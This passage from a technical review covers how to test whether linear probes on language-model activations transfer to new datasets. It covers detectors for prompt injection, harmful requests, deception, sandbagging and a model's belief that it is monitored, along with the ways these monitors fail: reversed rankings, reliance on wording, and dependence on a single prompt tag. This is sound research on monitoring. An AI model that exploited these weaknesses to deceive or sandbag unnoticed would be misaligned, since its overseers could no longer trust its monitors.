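Removing directions gave the most informative result. As a control, Fomin removed 16 random directions in each of ten runs, which changed the result by only −0.02 points on average. The directions that identify the dataset must therefore also contain information about the label, as expected from the algebra of linear erasure when label and source are correlated. Changes on individual datasets were much larger than the average. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34.4 on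 InjecAgent.

The weighting schemes could not have separated label from source in datasets that contain only one label. Every Mosscap prompt, for example, is an attempt to extract a password, so there are no benign Mosscap prompts to weight.

### What the pooled AUROC mixes together

Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. AUROC compares positive with negative examples, so it can't be computed on a held-out dataset with only one label. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all the folds and computed a single AUROC of 0.912.

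Based on the datasets' sizes and label shares, about 98% of the pairs in this calculation consist of a malicious prompt from one dataset and a benign prompt from another. Each fold has its own probe, so the two scores in such a pair also come from different probes. An offset can put these pairs in the wrong order, as in the earlier example of encyclopaedia and news statements.

David and colleagues found that one of their neural-network probes had an average AUROC of 0.844 within the seven mixed datasets, but an AUROC of only 0.747 when they pooled the scores from those datasets.

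The cross-validation score of 0.996 is also computed almost entirely from such pairs. In that test, the probe has trained on both datasets, so it can give all the prompts from one of them higher scores. The difference between 0.996 and 0.912 therefore measures how much the result depends on having seen the datasets, but not how much worse the probe gets at ranking prompts within a dataset.

The datasets with both labels are better evidence on that point. When each of the six was held out in turn, AUROC within the held-out dataset ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, code and tables, to 0.994 on SafeGuard. An offset can't explain 0.655, so the probe does make ranking errors on some new datasets.

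Fomin also compared cross-validation with held-out results on datasets that contain both labels. The weighted gap was 12.5 points on five of them, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. With BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, it was 41.1. The gap therefore also occurs on test sets with both labels. Fomin doesn't state the measure, but if it is accuracy, the 12.5 points include errors from a misplaced cutoff.

A probe tested on a mixed dataset such as Qualifire is still trained on single-label datasets such as Mosscap and Enron, and may have learned shortcuts from them. A researcher could measure the effect of those datasets by training probes only on mixed datasets and repeating the test. The study gives strong evidence that cross-validation overstates performance on new datasets, but the size of the overstatement is much less certain, and the study doesn't prove the cause.

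### An early test of truth probes

Researchers had already used transfer matrices to test whether language models have a single direction for truth. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) combined 18 datasets from three earlier papers, with questions on topics from city locations to film reviews. It used eight methods to fit linear probes on each dataset at ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, then scored each of the resulting 1,440 probes on all 18 datasets.

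Some datasets are harder than others, so the analysis uses recovered accuracy, which is the transferred probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe fitted on the scored dataset itself, capped at 100%. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best one, a difference of class averages fitted on a topic-classification dataset, recovered 92.8% on average.

Those figures overstate how well the probes transfer, because a coin flip also recovers much of the best direct probe's accuracy. It recovers 51% when the best direct probe is 99% accurate, and 77%, close to the 80% mark, when that probe is only 65% accurate. Finding one good probe among 1,440 is also easier than showing that truth probes usually transfer.

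Probes transferred best between datasets from the same paper, so the matrix showed three clusters, one for each paper, which an average would hide. Each paper had its own prompt format. One offered two choices, another ended each question with a phrase about the probability of the answer being plausible, and the third used plain statements. The clusters suggest that format affected the probe directions, although the papers also covered different subjects.

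Performance within a dataset also did not reliably predict which method would transfer. Linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference of averages for the variation within each class, did better than the plain difference on familiar datasets but worse on new ones. One of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* replied that they had seen the same thing, and that truth probes seemed to transfer better in larger Llama 2 models.

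### Deception probes and reversed rankings

Transfer has been less reliable for deception. In August 2026, a researcher tested probes on three datasets from the safety organisation Apollo Research. One contains role-play dialogues, another replies about concealed insider trading, and the third sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers worse than it could. Apollo had reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for its own probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which also wrote the replies.

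The new test ran the same replies through five smaller models (1 to 9 billion parameters) and fitted a probe on each dataset using the average activation over the reply. Each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset. Over the 30 transfers to another dataset, the mean was 0.468.

Although that mean is close to chance, probes fitted on role-play ranked the sandbagging replies in reverse on all five models, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. The other 25 transfers averaged about 0.52. Multiplying the role-play probes' scores by −1 would give AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but an operator would have to label some examples from the new dataset to know that the sign needed changing.

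These results don't contradict Apollo's, because the models here are much smaller and didn't generate the replies, and the probes select tokens differently.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested deception probes on ten deception datasets in which the probed model, Gemma-2-9B, wrote the replies. They trained their default probe on factual sentences placed after an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person.

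| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 |
| Best instructions for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Probes fitted and tested on the same dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the label was almost always readable, but no single direction worked on all of them. On the dataset where a model lies under pressure about facts it knows, the default probe tended to rank examples in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.374. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised this to 0.697.

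Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are several kinds of deception and that an organisation should match its probe to the kind it worries about. Their 0.797 is too optimistic as a forecast because they chose each set of instructions after seeing its score on the test data. They also report that when they knew the kind of deception in advance, targeted probes often beat the default on synthetic data. This result supports their advice better than the 0.797 does.

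### What can reverse a ranking

An offset adds the same amount to every score in a dataset, so it cannot change how the examples rank. Centring the sandbagging activations therefore cannot raise the AUROC of 0.157.

A reversal requires the difference between the classes to point the other way along w, which can happen even if deception itself looks the same in both datasets. Suppose deceptive role-play replies differ from honest ones by (1, 2) on average, where the first coordinate represents deception and the second an informal style. A probe that uses the difference between class averages then has w = (1, 2). If deceptive sandbagging replies differ from honest ones by (1, −1), because they are less informal, the gap along w is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. The deceptive replies score lower on average, even though they are still higher on the deception coordinate.

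With difference-of-averages probes, swapping the training and test datasets gives the same dot product, so if the average gap is negative in one direction, it must also be negative in the other. A researcher can check whether the two corresponding cells of the transfer matrix agree. Logistic regression doesn't guarantee this symmetry.

A single named dataset may also contain several corpora, and an offset in probe scores between them can reverse the overall ranking. This probably happens in the sandbagging data. Most of the deceptive replies answer questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and most of the honest ones answer questions from MMLU, a general exam. Classifying replies by benchmark alone gives an AUROC of 0.946. If the role-play probe assigns lower scores to WMDP replies because of their subject, most deceptive replies will rank below most honest ones.

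This could also help explain why probes fitted on the sandbagging data reached 0.99 to 1.00 on its held-out examples, even in the smallest model. Computing AUROC separately for WMDP and MMLU would test this, but the 912 replies sampled for a follow-up included only 29 honest replies to WMDP questions and 21 deceptive replies to MMLU questions.

The follow-up examined format instead. The researcher replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer, and fitted two role-play probes, one on activations averaged over the whole reply and one on the last four tokens. The AUROCs are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

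| Tokens averaged | Original reply | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same replacement raised one score by about 0.21 and lowered the other by about 0.19. Averaging over the last four tokens also removed the reversal on the original replies, but the probe was then not far above chance. The result depends heavily on the choice of tokens.

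This result doesn't show that format caused the reversal, because the fixed sentence removed both the layout and the reasoning that had led to the "deceptive" label, and it always put the answer near the end. In exploratory tests, removing only the formatting tags had not noticeably improved transfer.

### Where transfer works better

Results for grammar are more encouraging. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) built probes from the difference between average activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main English benchmark, BLiMP, has 67 datasets, each covering one narrow phenomenon, such as a form of verb agreement, so researchers can train a probe on one phenomenon and test it on another.

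Li and Kim report transfer across a broad range of phenomena and, to some degree, across languages. Before fitting, they subtracted the average activation for each token so that the probe could not succeed by recognising the word itself. As a control, they tested probes on the token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical. Accuracy there ranged from 2.62 points below to 1.65 points above that of probes fitted on shuffled labels.

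A probe counted as successful if it beat the shuffled-label probes by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 points. This guards against false positives, but a probe with 56% accuracy could pass where guessing gives 50%. The number of successful transfers is therefore evidence of a shared direction, but not of a detector that works well on every phenomenon. The BLiMP datasets also share a format, so holding one out tests the probe on a new phenomenon but not on a new kind of text.

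For other concepts, researchers can try fitting probes on more kinds of text. Checkervarty measured how much this helps by fitting probes on every kind of conversation, then on every kind except the one being tested. The table shows how much of the full set's AUROC gain remained, as a share, when the tested kind was left out.

| Concept | Model-written examples | Existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
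| High-stakes situation | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 90% | 76% |
| Reply follows the instruction | about 67% | 51% |

A probe typically needed only 7 to 11 model-written examples of the right kind of conversation to make half its eventual gain, whichever concept it detected. With a mixture of kinds, it needed about the same number for high-stakes situations, about twice as many for harmful replies and about five times as many for instruction following. For instruction following, a researcher with a limited budget should therefore add new kinds of conversation before adding more examples of familiar ones.

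Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, changed the probe's inputs instead. For deception, they had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist. Their method then has three steps:

1. Average the activations for each character and subtract the average over all characters.
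2. Find the three directions along which the characters differ most.
3. Reduce every activation in the labelled datasets to its projections on these directions, and fit a logistic regression on those three numbers.

The directions come from the characters rather than the labelled datasets, so the probe has less opportunity to learn the quirks of one dataset. On five deception and five sycophancy datasets, the method improved most transfers from one dataset to another, especially where an ordinary probe had done badly. It made some results worse when the fitting and test examples came from the same dataset, which is a reasonable tradeoff if the probe has to work on new text.

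The evidence is still thin because the test sets are small. They have between 22 and 201 examples, and an AUROC of 0.75 on 40 balanced examples has a standard error of about 0.08. The sycophancy datasets also formed two groups, with good transfer within each group but poor transfer between them. The new coordinates improved transfer between the groups, but Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such groups reflect different states of the model or how they constructed the directions.

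### Planning and reporting the test

The number of held-out datasets limits how precisely a researcher can estimate the probe's accuracy on new ones. In Fomin's study, the mean accuracy over the 17 held-out datasets was 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points between datasets. If we treat these datasets as a random sample of possible datasets, the standard error of the mean is 16.4 / √17, or about 4 points, and the 95% interval is roughly 72% to 89%. Treating the 105,000 prompts as independent would give a standard error of about 0.1 points.

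More prompts from the same sources would barely narrow the wider interval. Halving its width would take about 68 datasets. With three datasets and the same variation, the interval would extend about 40 points either side of the mean. These figures are rough, because researchers do not pick datasets at random and the probes for different folds share most of their training data.

The researcher should report results for each held-out dataset separately, with the number of examples under each label. For a dataset with both labels, the report should give both AUROC and accuracy at a cutoff chosen on the other datasets, so that readers can tell whether the probe ranks examples incorrectly or its scores are shifted relative to the cutoff. For a dataset with only one label, the researcher can report only the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. The report should point out any AUROC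 well below 0.5, because averaging it with good results makes a probe that ranks the labels in reverse look only slightly weak.

Choosing the layer by its average result on the held-out datasets is another way of choosing on the test set. Fomin chose the layer this way when comparing four models. The choice can matter a good deal, since accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across seven combinations of layer and token position. To avoid this problem, the researcher can run a second leave-one-dataset-out test within each fold's training datasets, use those results to choose the layer, and use the fold's held-out dataset only for the final score.

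The datasets also need to differ in the ways that future text might. If they all consist of multiple-choice questions, leaving one out doesn't test how the probe performs on chat. Fomin recommends covering different formats and kinds of attack, and using a source classifier to check that the datasets are distinguishable. Searching for shared texts is also necessary, because 10.5% of the prompts in this collection, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset.

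Researchers can hold out similar datasets as a group. Fomin grouped them by category of attack. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when AdvBench and HarmBench were both left out of training, so much of the earlier result had depended on training on one while testing on the other. On LLMail, however, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the two other sets of hidden injections were also left out, so training on a similar dataset can make a probe worse on a new one.

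## Checking whether the score follows the concept or the wording

Holding out whole datasets shows how well a probe transfers, but not what it detects. If the same words mark false statements in every dataset, a probe that detects only those words will still transfer well. Researchers can narrow down what the probe detects with four more checks, listed from least to most work.

| Check | What the researcher needs | What a good result rules out |
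|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | The texts and labels | That simple word counts explain the score |
| Labels shuffled within each source | Many refits of the probe | That the source alone explains the score |
| Edited texts | New texts and their activations | That the score depends on the wording the edit changed |
| Removal of the direction | Control over the activations while the model runs | That the direction plays no part in the behaviour tested |

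### Classifiers that see only the text

A word-count classifier represents a text by how often each word occurs and ignores word order. TF-IDF, a common variant, gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. Both can also count short word sequences, called n-grams. The researcher trains the classifier on the same split as the probe and tests it on the same held-out datasets. Researchers used blind classifiers in a similar way to expose flawed membership benchmarks.

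A TF-IDF baseline can be much harder to beat than shuffled labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports both for a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a text describes. The probe's accuracy was 63.6%, which is 53 points above the shuffled-label baseline (10.6%) but only 9 points above TF-IDF (54.6%). A probe on the initial token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, scored 54.5%, about the same as TF-IDF.

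In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used such a baseline to re-examine probes for malicious prompts. For each pair of one harmful and one harmless dataset, they fitted a linear classifier to the last token's final-layer activation. It was more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same pair. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word or n-gram, weighted by how much more common it is under one label than the other. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs.

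All the malicious prompts in each pair came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so both classifiers could succeed by recognising the dataset. The baseline shows that this test was easy to pass without a language model, but not that the probe used the same words as the baseline, because two classifiers can have equal accuracy for different reasons.

Texts with misleading wording better show whether the score follows the concept or the wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a user's query requires, then tested them on 220 queries with deliberately misleading surface cues. The table gives the share of queries for which the classifier got all three parts of the label right. The probe was fitted on Llama 3.1 8B.

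| Classifier | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| N-grams | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe's lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points to 22, so the probe must have used something the baselines missed. But its accuracy fell by 34 points, so the misleading words probably affected it too, unless these queries were harder.

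A probe can beat a text-only classifier on average but do no better on classes that can be identified from the text alone. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for different reasoning steps beat the best text-only classifier overall on all three models. But for steps that break a problem into parts, the text-only classifier was slightly ahead on one measure, because models tend to introduce those steps with stock phrases.

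The choice of baseline also affects what a tie with the probe means. A language model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could in principle match any probe. If word counts match the probe, that suggests simple cues are enough for the test, but a large fine-tuned text model may match it by learning the concept itself.

More elaborate methods for reading activations need a baseline that measures how well they do without the activations. Activation oracles, for example, are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many of the oracles' apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation, and that an oracle can sometimes answer from its own knowledge. It recommends also running the oracle without activations.

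### Control tasks and what they miss

A probe with many adjustable weights may learn to predict a property even if the activations are not organised around it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it every time the word occurred, so "river" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the one assigned to each word.

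Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can also memorise most of the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher there, at 31.4.

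*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best classifier for that task only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests contradicted this. Activations can help a probe predict even random tags, because they contain information about which word the model is reading.

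With several corpora, a more serious problem is that a probe can have high selectivity just by detecting the source, because randomising the labels also breaks their link with the source. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. In the running example of encyclopaedia sentences (A) and chat statements (B), however, a probe that detects only the source is 80% accurate on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, so its selectivity is about 30 points even though it cannot detect falsehood.

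### Shuffling labels within each source

The solution is to shuffle the labels separately within the encyclopaedia sentences and within the chat statements. A still has 200 "false" labels and B still has 800, but within each source the labels are no longer related to the statements. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) explains that this kind of shuffle preserves the confounder's links to both the label and the features.

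In *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, Chaibub Neto (2018) sets out the procedure for medical classifiers, where the confounder might be age or gender:

1. Split the data into training and test sets.
2. Shuffle the labels within each level of the confounder, separately in the two sets.
3. Refit the classifier on the shuffled training labels and score it on the shuffled test labels.
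4. Repeat many times, and count how often the result is at least as good as the one with the real labels.

The next table shows the best accuracy a probe could achieve in the running example, depending on which information the activations contain. The figures are for a probe that can read this information perfectly and has enough training data.

| Information in the activations | Real labels | Labels shuffled freely | Labels shuffled within source |
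|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Falsehood only | 100% | 50% | 68% |
| Source and falsehood | 100% | 50% | 80% |

If the activations reveal the source, a real accuracy of 80% is no better than the baseline, and 95% is 15 points above it. Predicting from the source alone also gives an AUROC of 0.80 on the pooled statements.

One of Chaibub Neto's simulations had a strong confounder and a real signal. The shuffled results were close to an AUROC of 0.9, and the unshuffled result was about 0.98. Another simulation had no real signal. Its AUROC was still about 0.75, but 59% of the shuffled results were at least as good.

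Chaibub Neto also proposes treating a shuffled average above chance as evidence that the classifier has learned the confounder. This can mislead. In the second row of the table, the activations contain no information about the source, but the shuffled average is still 68%. Most false statements are in B, where most of the shuffled labels are also "false", so a falsehood detector's outputs match the shuffled labels more often than not. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) raises this objection. The shuffle is a sound test of whether the probe has learned something beyond the source, but not of whether it uses the source.

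If each source has only one label, as in Wang and colleagues' pairs of datasets, shuffling labels within sources changes nothing, so the real and shuffled scores are identical. This correctly shows that the data can't separate source from label. When rows are related, such as 200 activations from one conversation with the same label, the researcher should exchange labels between whole conversations from the same source.

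Researchers can shuffle within other groups too. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a model's step-by-step solutions and inserted them one at a time into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly, and trained probes to predict this label. Activations from early in a solution led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by detecting an activation's position in the solution.

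They therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Averaged over 25 tasks, the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.836 with the real labels and 0.552 with the shuffled ones. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 0.796 and 0.532. Position alone does not explain the result. But the shuffle also breaks any link between the label and the question, so the probes could still have scored higher by recognising questions on which insertion tends to work. Computing the AUROC within each question would test this.

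### Editing the text

The first two checks use existing texts, but the researcher can also edit texts to test directly how the probe responds to a change. Rewriting "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" as "It is the Black Sea that the Danube flows into" should leave a falsehood score about the same, while replacing "Black" with "Baltic" should raise it. The researcher keeps the probe fixed and compares how much each kind of edit changes the score over many statements. If rewording typically changes the score as much as making a statement false does, the probe is unreliable on new text, even if its AUROC on the original statements is 1.

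Wang and colleagues tested whether their probes responded to harmful content or to the way a request was worded. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with harmless content and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased these requests to change their structure as well. The table gives the share of requests that each probe classified as malicious when the harmless training prompts came from the Alpaca dataset.

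| Model and source of the requests | Harmful content replaced | Then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B, HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The first column is strong evidence that the probes did not need harmful content to call a request malicious. The second is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the structure of typical malicious instructions, but the probes may instead have called anything unfamiliar harmless. When fitted on other harmful datasets, they detected at most 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 30.5% in HarmBench. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests would help decide between these explanations. If the probes called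 those paraphrases harmless too, the explanation would be that paraphrasing had moved the text away from the training data.

Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes classified 40% to 80% of them as malicious. When asked directly, the language models classified prompts from two harmful and two harmless datasets with 96.5% to 100% accuracy. The models could evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the errors more likely came from how the researchers had fitted the probes.

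*The Illusion of Intent*, a workshop paper, reports an even larger effect from deleting words. Removing the words that best predicted malicious intent lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probe almost completely reversed its ranking rather than just losing information. This may be because the deletion changed malicious prompts more than harmless ones and shifted their scores in opposite directions. If so, part of the fall may come from the editing itself.

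Deleting any text from a prompt might lower a probe's performance, so a control should delete unrelated text of the same length. In a self-published audit from 2026, a researcher examined a probe meant to detect whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the researcher removed one tag from the prompt, but hardly changed when they removed a random span of the same length, so the drop came from losing that particular tag.

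The researcher concluded that the probe had read the tag, which stated whether the user was on the free or paid tier, and not the model's belief about whether it was being monitored. But the tag was also how the model could form that belief, so without it even a probe that read the belief perfectly would fall to 0.50. A better test would keep the tag and reverse its meaning in half the prompts, by telling the model that only paid conversations are monitored. In those prompts, a probe that reads the tag would give the wrong answer, while one that reads the belief would still be right.

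*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the original tests before any text was removed. The models differed as well as the text, so the missing text may not account for the whole difference.

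### Refitting the probe on edited text

When a fixed probe fails on edited text, the researcher can fit a new probe on that text to find out whether the activations still contain the information.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, edited true and false statements and refitted their probes for each kind of edit. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and negated them. On one set of simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the edits. AUROC then fell as the statements became less predictable to the language model. Translation reduced it sharply even without making the text less predictable, while negation did not change the AUROC of a small neural-network probe.

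Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's internal representation of truth depends on how closely a statement resembles its training data, but their results do not directly measure how well a fixed direction transfers. The negation result shows the difference, because earlier research found that neural-network probes fitted on ordinary statements often failed on negated ones. Some of the edits may also have destroyed the information needed to judge the statement. For example, a few typos can make "Danube" unrecognisable, and no probe could then recover where the river ends.

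Haller and colleagues also asked the model whether each statement was true. Its answers worsened faster than the probes' results, with a slope of −0.64 against −0.43 for the linear probe, so the edits had made the task harder for the model too. Researchers who test a probe on reworded text should include this comparison, because a probe for a model's knowledge should not be expected to succeed when the model no longer recognises the claim.

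### When a probe may properly use the text

One reply to these findings is that the text is legitimate evidence. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful because of what it says, and a probe that ignored the words could not detect this. For some concepts, the words alone are nearly enough for detection. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking. For sentiment, TF-IDF reached only 0.83, while a transferred probe reached 0.97, because the meaning of phrases such as "not bad" depends on how the words combine.

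The reply holds if the claim is only that the probe can flag a certain kind of text, and if the same evidence will be available when the probe is in use. The operator then has to ask whether the probe improves on a text classifier enough to justify using it. False positives on harmless requests still count against the probe, because the wording of those requests led to the wrong answer.

The reply doesn't hold if the claim is that a probe can detect something the text conceals. A sandbagging probe is valuable mainly when the model's answers look like honest mistakes. If the system prompt tells the model to answer badly, anyone can find the instruction by reading the transcript. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* notes that removing such text is already standard practice when evaluating monitors that read a model's output.

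Claims about transfer fall in between. A falsehood probe has to use the words "Danube" and "Baltic", because they are part of the claim. It may also use a clue that occurs only in the corpus it was fitted on, such as an editor's preference for rare place names. The probe can reasonably use that clue on more sentences by the same editor, but the clue gives no reason to expect the probe to work on chat.

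### Removing the direction from the activations

The last check is whether the model uses the information the probe detects. A monitor doesn't need this check if its correlations are reliable, but a claim about what the model believes or relies on does.

If w has length 1, the researcher removes the direction by replacing each activation x with

x′ = x − (w·x)w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then w·x = 2 and x′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of zero along w. The model then continues from x′, and the researcher measures whether its behaviour changes.

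*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, and found that a probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on that property.

The 2026 audit also tested a direction for refusal, using harmful and harmless prompts with the same trigger words. The probe's AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.59 for simple text statistics. Removing the direction reduced the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed it by 2 points. This is good evidence that the model uses something along the direction. But a random direction is a lenient control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, an activation usually has only a small component along it. Removing an unrelated direction with similar variance would be a fairer comparison.

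A change in the model's behaviour after removing the direction w doesn't show that the model uses the concept. If w combines falsehood with chat style, the behaviour may change because the model uses chat style. The researcher should therefore remove the source direction separately and check that performance on unrelated tasks hasn't dropped.

If removing the information a probe reads doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Suppose two values in an assistant's activations, a and b, are both 1 when a user's claim is false and 0 when it is true, and the assistant corrects the user whenever a + b is greater than 0.5. A probe on a alone has an AUROC of 1. Removing a leaves b = 1 for false claims, so the assistant still corrects them. Removing b alone has no effect either, but removing both stops the corrections. Later layers may also rebuild what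 the researcher removed from an earlier one.

The researcher should therefore train new probes after the removal, at the same layer and at later ones. If these probes can still detect the concept, the null result is weak evidence about whether the model uses it. If neither linear nor non-linear probes can detect the concept and the behaviour is unchanged, the behaviour probably doesn't depend on the concept.

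The fitting method can also affect the result. In another self-published experiment from 2026, removing a difference-of-averages direction for refusal from Gemma-2 raised refusals by 3 percentage points. The researcher then refitted the direction after removing the main direction of variation within the classes, and removing this new direction lowered refusals by 17 points. For sycophancy in Llama-3, removing the difference-of-averages direction reduced the behaviour but removing the logistic regression direction did not, although both detected it well. Finding no effect from removing one fitted direction is therefore weak evidence about the concept.

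**Why steering is weaker evidence.** Suppose a researcher steers with a direction w, but the model uses another direction, u, whose cosine with w is 0.2. If an activation is one unit along u, adding 10w raises its component along u from 1 to 3, which could easily change the output. Removing w lowers that component from 1 to 0.96, which probably won't. A large enough steering vector can therefore make a merely correlated direction look important. It can also take the activations far outside their normal range.

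In the audit of the refusal direction, adding the direction raised the refusal rate to 98%, well above the rate for any control direction. Subtracting it changed the rate by only 18 points, about the same as the 17 points for a direction at right angles to it. A researcher who tested only addition would have missed this similarity to the control.

Successful steering may not show what a direction represents either. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from activations that had produced the correct answer when inserted and activations that had not. Turning Llama's activation towards this direction raised its accuracy from 46% to 85%. But this method uses the correct answer to each question, so the directions may have carried information about that answer. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even though their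 probes could predict which activations would succeed on unseen questions.
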